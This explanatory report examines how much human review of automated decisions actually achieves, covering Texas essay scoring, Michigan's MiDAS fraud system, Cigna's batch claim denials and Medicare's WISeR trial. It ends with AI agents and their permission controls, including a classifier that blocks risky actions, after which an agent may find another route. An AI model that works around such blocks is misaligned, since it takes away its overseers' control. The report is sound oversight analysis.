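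Each participant received a sample solution and 82 test answers that OpenAI's o4-mini model had already marked. The researchers told them that the university's exam rules required a person to check the system's marks, much as EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Participants had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this frustrating and inefficient. "You still had to read everything," one psychologist complained. Another knew that the task was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam.

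Their instinct was sound, because marking an answer independently is the most reliable way to notice that the AI's mark is wrong. It is close to the dual marking that Jisc recommends. But nobody can do it properly in 15 seconds, so the participants began discussing which answers to check.

One idea was to check answers with no marks or full marks, and unusual answers, where the groups expected the AI to do worst. Another was to look for students the AI had failed by mistake, since those errors do the most damage. Some groups also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun. That would make the job more bearable, but there is no reason to think the AI makes more mistakes on answers that are fun to check.

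The participants felt differently about raising marks than about lowering them. One who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for points that the AI had missed and enjoyed the work more, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student". This is true of a weekly exercise, but when students compete for a limited number of places, a generous mark for one can keep another out. If overseers generally prefer to raise marks, their review will remove harsh errors and leave generous ones.

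At a second session, the groups designed the screen they would have liked to use. They wanted it to make clear that their job was to oversee the marking, not redo it. Two groups deliberately left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the task. With this change, people would supervise the marking as a whole instead of approving each answer. It would discourage them from clicking "accept" 82 times without thinking, but the record would no longer show which answers anyone had looked at.

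Participants also wanted company while marking. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or creative answers with other tutors, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that making the AI seem more like a coworker may bias the people meant to check it.

Workshop participants most often asked for more information about the AI, including how confident it was in each mark. One psychologist would have started with the least confident marks, "where they need me most". The workshops did not measure how many errors participants found, so it is unclear from them whether this would work better than checking answers at random. Texas has directed human checks to low-confidence marks since December 2023.

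### How Texas divides the marking

More than 3.2 million Texas students took the reading tests of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) in spring 2026. The state had redesigned STAAR to have fewer multiple-choice questions and more written answers, which take far longer to mark. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, then brought in what it calls an automated scoring engine.

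To build the engine, the agency collected thousands of answers that people had already scored. The engine measures features of each answer related to its meaning and writing quality, as the agency explained in Hays Free Press' *STAAR written answers to be graded by computer*. It uses the human scores to link these features to scores, then gives a new answer the score that a person would be expected to give. It is therefore built to match human scoring, including any bad habits the original scorers shared.

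The agency has resisted calling the engine artificial intelligence because it does not learn from one answer to the next. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the engine may still use technology similar to that behind chatbots, and that its introduction surprised some educators. A fixed engine has the advantage of giving the same essay the same score in April and in May. But if it scores a certain kind of essay wrongly, it will do so every time until someone changes it. Whether the engine learns during scoring also does not affect whether a person reads a student's work.

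The engine scores each answer first, and the agency then sends about 25% of them to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. They fall into three groups:

- **Low-confidence answers**, where the engine's score is likely to be unreliable.
- **Unusual answers**, which differ from those used to build the engine or contain wording typical of off-topic responses.
- **A random sample**, which lets the agency check the engine's work.

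When a person scores one of these answers, that score becomes official, as ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains. The agency also compares human scores with the engine's throughout the scoring period. People score every written answer in the Spanish versions of the tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*.

The agency checked the arrangement after the spring 2024 tests and reported in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* that the engine met all its performance criteria for every question on the random sample, but did poorly on the low-confidence answers. The poor results are reassuring in one respect, because they mean that the confidence rating does pick out answers that a person should score. The random sample is the only evidence about mistakes on high-confidence answers.

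An agency spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, says the system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring". People supplied the standard and score many of the hardest answers, but about three-quarters of answers receive a score without anyone reading them. For those answers, a person is on the loop at best, because someone will read them only if there is a reason to score them again.

### An example of confidence routing

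Suppose a state has 100,000 essays to score and, like Texas, sends a quarter of them to people. The other numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity we assume the human scorers never make a mistake.

| Essays | Number | Engine's score is wrong | Who sets the final score | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 15,000 | 4,500 | A person | 0 |
| Unusual | 5,000 | 2,000 | A person | 0 |
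| High confidence, in the random sample | 5,000 | 200 | A person | 0 |
| High confidence, not in the sample | 75,000 | 3,000 | The engine | 3,000 |
| **All essays** | **100,000** | **9,700** | | **3,000** |

With confidence routing, people read 25% of the essays and correct 69% of the errors. If they instead read 25,000 essays chosen at random, they would correct only about 2,425 errors, or 25%. Confidence routing is therefore a good way to use a limited number of hours.

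But all 3,000 remaining errors are in essays where the engine's confidence was high. These might be fluent essays that miss the point of the question, or good essays whose arguments follow an order that was rare in its training data. The confidence rating is a simple form of self-evaluation, which AI agents do much more extensively, and a system that scores an essay wrongly can also be wrong about how reliable that score is.

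The state could reduce errors by treating more essays as low confidence. Suppose the next 20,000 least certain essays contain 1,600 errors. People would have to read about 12 or 13 of these essays to find each error, compared with three or four in the original low-confidence group. The more essays the state adds, the more reading each correction takes, and some errors will remain until people read every essay.

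The random sample corrects only 200 errors, one for every 25 essays read. It is mainly useful for estimating how many wrong scores remain, which the state could not otherwise do. Since 4% of the sampled essays had the wrong score, the state can estimate that about 3.5% to 4.5% of the other high-confidence essays do too, or between 2,600 and 3,400 of the 75,000 that nobody read.

A sample can also show which students the errors affect, if someone checks for this. Suppose 2,000 of the 80,000 high-confidence essays come from students who write in a style that the engine misreads, and it scores 800 of them wrong. The sample would contain about 125 of these essays, about 50 of them with wrong scores. The error rate for these students would be 40%, even though the overall rate of 4% might seem acceptable. The state could then send every essay of this kind to a person.

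The human scorers who check the sample should not see the engine's score before giving their own. If they did, they might agree with it too readily, and the engine would appear more accurate than it is.

The e-Assessment Association praises a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of answers, and people reviewed the answers the AI was less confident about. To judge the project, an exam board would need to know how many of the disagreements, fewer than 9% of answers, were in the low-confidence group. An exam board in England could not use this arrangement for a qualification, because AI would be the sole marker of every answer that a person did not review.

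### The dispute over zeros

The number of students who got zero for their writing rose sharply after the Texas engine scored its first tests, in December 2023. Critics blamed the engine. The agency said there were other causes, including the large number of students retaking the test.

ESC Region 13, a regional education service centre, includes in its list of "misconceptions" the belief that the engine marks more harshly than people. It points out that the agency tried the engine before introducing it, on answers from spring 2023 that had all been scored by people. The agency also offered districts more information about certain December essays so they could answer questions.

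The agency's explanation is plausible, because students who retake a test have usually done badly the first time. Comparing December's zeros with those from spring, when most students take the tests, would make any scoring method look harsh. But the trial on spring essays does not show that the engine scored December's essays fairly, because the engine may score average essays well and still be too harsh on short or confused ones. People could test this by scoring a random selection of the December essays that got zero, without knowing the engine's scores. If they also gave nearly all of them zero, the students' writing was the cause.

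### Asking for a second reading

If a student receives a low score, the school district can ask for a person to rescore the test. A family that doubts a score therefore has to persuade the district to ask. The district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Texas Tribune. The agency also rescored longer answers without a request, at no cost, if the student was one point short of the next performance level. People do all the rescoring.

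Texas school districts rarely used to ask for tests to be rescored. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The reviews in 2026 raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before.

The engine had originally scored 58% of the answers whose scores were raised. People had scored the other 42%, even though they score only about a quarter of all answers. An answer first scored by a person was therefore about twice as likely to have its score raised as one first scored by the engine. People receive the most difficult answers, and districts choose which tests to send back, so this does not mean that people are worse at scoring. A second reader often disagrees with the first, whether the first was a person or the engine.

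Nobody rechecked most of the written reading answers, so the share whose scores changed, under 0.5%, doesn't give the error rate. The requests covered about 2% of students, if each was for a different student, and roughly one request in five led to a higher score. Districts presumably sent back the tests they thought most likely to go up, so the rate among the remaining students should be much lower. Even if it were a tenth as high, about 65,000 more students would have scores that are too low. The agency could make a better estimate from its random sample, which includes essays that nobody complained about.

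People in Texas disagree about why the requests have increased. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores, and she sees "a bit of a trust problem". Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks that superintendents have heard about rescoring from each other and from the media. The numbers fit Matney's explanation slightly better. Requests tripled while successful ones only doubled, so the share that succeeded fell from about 31% to 21%. If teachers were finding more bad scores, the share would probably have fallen less. But both could be right, since a district is more likely to try rescoring if it already distrusts the scores.

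The results also matter to districts, because STAAR scores feed into the A-to-F ratings that Texas gives its schools, and the state can replace a district's elected board if one of its schools does badly for several years. Dallas requested rescores of more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% of them received a higher score. The district estimates that requested and automatic rescores together helped five of its schools get a better rating, one moving from a D to a C and four from a C to a B. For a student, a couple of points can determine whether they graduate or have to take extra lessons.

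This gives districts a reason to look for some errors but not others. A district gains most from finding a student who is just below a cutoff, and at least one used the free rescoring to decide to pay for rescores for students who were two points short. It gains nothing from reporting an essay that was scored too high. The corrections therefore favour students near a cutoff in districts that have the staff and money to pursue them. More than 250 of Texas's about 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for rescores in 2026. One that didn't, North East in San Antonio, had reviewed its scores and concluded that rescoring would not help its students or its ratings.

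Kobersky says that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many people, delay the results and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about $5 or $6 for each student who takes a reading test. Costs to the districts offset some of this saving. If they paid $50 for each of the roughly 51,000 requests that did not raise a score, they spent about $2.6 million, plus the staff time needed to choose which tests to send.

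Texas has also corrected scores without being asked. In its annual review of the 2026 tests, the agency had experts recheck questions that students answer by typing a number, a word or a phrase. The scoring engine had not marked these. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, twice as many as the districts' requests had helped, as Menchaca reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026). Five districts and nine schools received a better rating as a result.

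Short answers are easier to correct in bulk, because once an expert decides that a phrase deserves credit, everyone who typed it can get the point. The agency can't do this with essays, because no two are the same. But if its random sample showed that the engine scored one kind of essay too low, it could have people rescore all the essays of that kind, including those from districts that had never sent back a test.

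## Benefit fraud in Michigan and medical claims in the United States: what a human sign-off changed

A person scoring a Texas essay has to read it to give it a score, but someone can sign a decision prepared by software without reading anything. Michigan's unemployment agency and American health insurers have relied on staff to sign such decisions, and their records give some idea of how much difference the sign-off made.

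### How Michigan's computer found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The program was simple by today's standards. It followed "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency had chosen. Five claimants later sued the contractors who had helped build it, among others, and the judge explained the process in a 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan).

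1. MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with what employers had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online contact had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, MiDAS found that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. It reached the same finding if she chose certain options, even if she indicated that any false information was unintentional.
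4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If she neither appealed nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud depends on intent, but MiDAS could not judge intent, so it treated failure to answer the agency's questionnaire as proof. The agency did not warn people of this in the questionnaire, although a consulting firm, CSG, had advised it to make clear that answering was not optional.

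People had many innocent reasons for not answering. MiDAS reviewed claims that had ended years earlier, and some of its letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013 and did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account in May 2014. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

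For the cases that MiDAS decided by itself, the agency's staff were out of the loop. Only the claimant could stop the process, by appealing, but many learned of the accusation after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. Even an appeal didn't always stop it. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it returned the money.

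### What staff involvement changed

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The MiDAS computer system had made some of these alone. In the others, it had started the case and referred it to an investigator. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

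| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Other reports give higher error rates for the computer. The best known, 93%, comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had looked at 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The state auditor's figure of 92% is for appeals, in which judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a good defence are more likely to appeal, so 85% is the better estimate for all cases.

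In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not tried to cheat. The accusation and the penalty were wrong, but these claimants could still owe the money they had been overpaid.

A breakdown that the agency had published three months earlier helps to explain why investigators' cases were also often reversed. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of those reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter.

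Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, this comes to $500 a week, so she seems to have been working during the eight weeks when she reported no wages. One real notice listed a claimant's earnings as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, a sign of averaging.

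The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging wages. An investigator who followed the agency's policy had no reason to catch the error, because the error was in the policy itself. Other reasons for reversal, such as new information from the claimant, account for about 1,900 of the 14,454 cases, or 13%. If the agency had never averaged wages, the reversal rate for cases with staff involvement might have been nearer 13% than 47.5%. This is a rough guess, because the agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some employers never did, and some of those claimants may really have worked while claiming.

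Human involvement could also be minimal. MiDAS recorded who carried out each stage of a case and entered "batch" when the computer did it. Kristen Mendyk's file showed that an employee had opened the cases, but the computer had moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

When the contractors asked the judge to dismiss the case, they used this kind of evidence to argue that human examiners, not the computer, had decided most of the five claims. The judge replied that this missed the point, because staff and software had to follow the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered.

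### Why the two rates are not an experiment

The error rate was 44% in cases that went to an investigator and 85% in those that did not, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to send, so the difference may not show how much investigators helped. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer would have been reversed even if every investigator had agreed with the computer. But if it sent them the hardest cases, they may have reduced errors by more than this difference.

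The agency also judged its own past work. By 2017 the computer had been discredited, and reviewers may have overturned its findings more readily than those of their colleagues. Missing data are another complication. Records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* showed that a fault in importing data often left MiDAS without information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. An investigator could fill such a gap by telephoning the claimant, but not by looking only at the same screen.

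For a fair test, the agency could have taken several hundred flagged cases and sent a random half to investigators. Someone who did not know which cases had been sent could then have checked all of them. The agency could have done this in the first month, before it took anyone's tax refund.

### Refunds, rulings and the settlement

The state said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Most people with reversed findings got no refund, because the agency had often collected nothing from them. The agency had also agreed to suspend collection of debts the automated system had produced, in order to settle a separate federal lawsuit.

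Bauserman and others also sued for damages in the state courts. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes their property. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which she thought the claimants could not get damages. Three months later the state agreed to settle for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

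*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people share the money. That is an average of roughly $6,700 each before costs. The group is small compared with the 44,000 reversed findings, partly because a 2019 ruling required claimants to act within six months of losing their property. State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the ruling had reduced the number of people who could be paid.

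The federal case went less well for claimants. The trial court found that the agency's questionnaires did not properly tell people they were accused of fraud. But in June 2023 the appeals court ruled, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, that two agency supervisors could not be held personally liable. The court left open whether the forms were lawful, but held that no earlier case had clearly forbidden using such forms with people in the claimants' position, who had notices and a right to appeal for months or years before they lost any money.

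### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds a claim

Federal rules required a public employee to establish the facts and decide who was eligible for unemployment benefits, but Michigan let MiDAS make many of its fraud findings alone. Similarly, health insurers in many American states must have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had been conducting these reviews.

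Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checks claims against a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna will cover each one. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks the claim for denial and puts it in a batch for a doctor to sign. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

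Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 of them, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed.

One of the denials Dopke signed was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. The test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

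Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment by automatically approving claims that carry the right diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that because the review happens after treatment, it does not deny anyone care. A spokesperson also told Becker's, a trade publication, that the report mischaracterised its handling of "routine, low-cost screenings". None of this explains the spreadsheet of denials, and Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said the company paid these claims before the system existed.

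ProPublica did not find out how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Michigan's review produced an error rate, whereas Cigna's records show only how fast the doctors worked. A list of approved tests may be right most of the time, and some of the tests it blocks may be useless. The doctors' signatures are no evidence either way, because the doctors did not look at the cases before signing.

In July 2023, patients in California filed a class action alleging that Cigna had broken a state law requiring individual review (Associated Press, 2023). Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) takes the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so it is not independent evidence of the speed. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue.

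### Medicare's reviewers in six states

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Private insurers often make doctors ask for approval before a treatment, which is called prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare has rarely done so, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). On 1 January 2026, Medicare started a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial began with 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators.

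Six technology companies, one in each state, review the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets their rules in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The companies use "enhanced technology", including AI, together with clinicians to check whether a request and its medical records meet Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Little is known about how the AI works or how accurate it is.

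A company can approve a request without a clinician, but before it refuses one on medical grounds, a clinician must review it and confirm that it fails the criteria. This puts the human check where a mistake would hurt the patient most, though it does not catch waste that the AI wrongly approves. A company can also dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is missing.

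A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. She can also treat the patient without approval and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. Doctors who skip the request have their bills reviewed before payment. From July 2026, those with at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90% can become exempt. Medicare then replaces approval beforehand with asynchronous review, in which the company checks no more than ten of their records a year.

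### The first months of WISeR

CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if a delay would endanger the patient's life or health. EFF, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. The University of Washington's hospitals used to get urgent approvals in one day and ordinary ones in three. By April 2026 both took 15 to 20 days, according to figures published by Senator Cantwell's office. Doctors in Ohio told CMS about patients crying in pain as they waited.

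Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters. Some letters from Virtix, in Washington, were blank or incomplete, and CMS also questioned the company's "denial patterns". Genzeon took full responsibility, while Zyter blamed technical problems, which it said had not affected clinical review.

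Requiring a clinician to sign off on every medical refusal does not prevent these delays, because a request that no clinician has reviewed is neither refused nor approved. Ohio nearly had automatic approvals instead. A month before the launch, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If a check on refusals breaks down, automatic approvals cost Medicare money, while leaving requests pending makes patients wait for care.

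The figures on refusals are harder to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Some refusals are probably due to missing paperwork, which a doctor can supply the next day. The share that companies later reversed would help separate careless refusals from sound ones, but CMS had released no comprehensive data by June 2026, according to a letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026).

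The letter cites figures from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where a government inspector found in 2018 that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. That is a warning about prior authorisation in general, but it doesn't measure WISeR, and people mostly appeal when they expect to win.

Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal officials argue prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal of WISeR, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled. WISeR was still running in early December.

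### How the companies earn their money

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. A company earns nothing for approving a request. It earns a payment for refusing one, but loses it if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or wins an appeal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS therefore believes that the companies have no incentive to refuse requests and every reason to decide correctly the first time.

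CMS is right when a doctor successfully contests a refusal, since the company has done the work for nothing, but not when the doctor or patient gives up. CMS also lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but EFF found that a low score reduces their pay by only 5% to 10%.

Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and 1,000 requests deserve refusal. If it makes no mistakes, it earns $100,000. If it also wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors give up on half of them, 1,050 refusals stand, and a 10% cut reduces its earnings to $94,500. But if it wrongly refuses 400 and doctors give up on half, it earns $108,000 even after the cut. With these invented numbers, mistakes become profitable once about 112 of them stand. CMS can still remove a company that refuses too much, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay over missed deadlines, so whether mistakes are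 profitable in practice depends a great deal on how closely CMS monitors the companies.

### What separates a decision from a signature

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials over two months, or 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the same period. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors.

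Doctors would also average 1.2 seconds per claim if they spent six minutes on one claim in 300 and no time on the rest. If they chose those claims at random, this would be a useful check of the software, provided that someone corrected the list when they found a fault. But the former doctors described clicking through 50 claims at a time, which does not suggest that they worked this way.

Michigan's investigators needed weekly wage figures from the employer or an explanation from the claimant. More time alone would not have been enough, because an investigator who spent an hour on a case but still averaged the wages would have repeated the error. Similarly, Allegheny County's call workers caught wrong risk scores by using information the tool lacked. Cigna's batches did not even include the patient's sex, according to two former doctors. Van Terheyden's first appeal shows that the file may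 not be enough either if the reader asks the wrong question.

A reviewer must also be free to disagree. CSG had advised Michigan's agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations instead of relying on automatic decisions alone. But it also proposed requiring a manager's approval only when the examiner disagreed with the system. CSG wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. Allegheny County had a similar rule for its highest scores, but its workers had their own evidence to show a supervisor.

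Freedom to disagree also doesn't help much if disagreement costs the reviewer or the institution money. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. The company also saved more when nobody looked closely. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor examining the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a denial. The company would probably have lost money if it had reviewed each one properly.

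Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, so the people best placed to notice a mistake would rarely report one. Michigan's agency had a financial interest too. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM). That doesn't prove anyone at the agency wanted false accusations, but it meant they didn't show up as a problem in the agency's accounts.

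An institution can test its reviewers without waiting for a lawsuit. The software can record whether they opened the file and how often they disagreed with it. If a reviewer agrees with the software 60,000 times in a month, either the software made no mistakes or the reviewer is not checking its decisions. To find out which, the institution could include some decisions it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer approves.

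### Laws that ask for more than a name

Some states had rules on human review before ProPublica's report. California required insurers to make a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. A former Cigna executive said that some colleagues had doubted whether PXDX was legal, but that the company's lawyers had approved it.

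California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is more specific. It has been in force since January 2025 and applies when a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must be competent in the clinical question and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not rely only on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

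The duty to consider the patient's history matters most for a system like Cigna's, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot have met it, whatever the record shows. The law also requires a professional's decision for a delay, which WISeR's rules do not. But it sets no minimum time for a case and does not deal with scorecards. It does not apply to WISeR, which is a federal programme, or to the many employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves under federal rules.

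Other laws forbid only decisions that a computer makes alone. Michigan now bars fraud findings based solely on mismatches a computer has identified. Washington, Texas and Arizona do not let AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, according to *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, by the software company Artificer Health. Under these laws, as under European law on solely automated decisions, it is hard to tell how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

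Michigan's law would have stopped MiDAS from issuing fraud findings overnight with no one involved, but it might not have stopped an investigator from averaging a claimant's wages and signing the result. A stronger rule would require the agency to name evidence of intent in each case beyond the mismatch and the unanswered questionnaire. An investigator who could find none would have to close the case.

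## AI agents that act over many steps and check their own work

MiDAS could accuse a claimant of fraud and take her tax refund without anyone's approval, but it followed only rules that Michigan's agency had chosen, whereas an AI agent selects its own steps. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as finding out why students are absent, and access to other software, such as the attendance register and the school's texting service. A language model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. This continues until the model marks the job as done. Often a second model, or the same one with different instructions, then checks whether the work is good enough.

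A person who reviews an essay score can compare it with the essay. But an agent may take 50 actions before anyone sees a result, and an early mistake can affect every later action.

### Chasing absences

Suppose a school with 1,200 students uses an AI agent to follow up on absences. At 9:30 each morning, about 70 students are absent, and 40 of them have no explanation on file.

| Step | Possible mistake | Possible control | Can the school undo it? |
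|---|---|---|---|
| Read the register and student records | A teacher saved the register late, so a student who is in class appears absent | Limit: no access to medical or counselling notes | Yes, unless private information has already gone elsewhere |
| Choose which absences to follow up | The agent overlooks a student | Switch: office staff see the list and can change it | Yes, if someone notices that morning |
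| Draft messages to parents | A draft mentions an appointment the parent did not know about | Gate: staff approve anything outside the standard wording | Yes |
| Send the messages | A text goes to a parent whom a court has barred from contact | Limit: approved numbers only, one text per student per day | No |
| Read replies and update the file | The agent records an illness as truancy | Switch: staff see each day's changes and can reverse them | Yes, unless someone has acted on the entry |
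| Refer a family to the authorities | The referral relies on earlier wrong entries | Gate: the head approves each referral | Only partly |

A school can't take back a text that a parent has read, though it can restore yesterday's attendance file from a backup. An agent may also send the same text twice if the texting service's confirmation gets lost, because it has no record that the message went out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another test, attaching a unique reference to each action, so that the receiving service could discard repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

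The school would do better to send a standard text automatically, asking the parent to call, and require a clerk's approval only for messages that say more. Approving all 40 texts would take a clerk only 20 minutes, at 30 seconds each, but if the clerk were ill, no parent would learn that a child who left home at eight had never arrived.

The clerk also needs to see more than the draft. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that sorts students' requests for support, sets their priority and drafts replies. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. The system has already selected the facts that seem relevant, so the summary may leave out an important detail from the student's message.

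### Which actions an agent takes without asking

Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that the AI company Anthropic makes mainly for programmers, separates actions that need approval from those that don't. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading files is not on that list, although in a school it may be the sensitive part. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

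Manual mode keeps the user in the loop for each of those actions. Auto mode puts her on the loop, because the work continues unless she interrupts it, and a classifier model decides which actions can go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

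Some limits are also set in advance. For example, the classifier should never approve sending private data to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An organisation can add its own prohibitions. A school using a similar agent to handle absences would need to, because a classifier designed to catch database deletions may not flag a text sent to the wrong parent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves.

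### Where long tasks go wrong

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is just under one half (0.99^69). Real runs differ because an agent can correct a mistake, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

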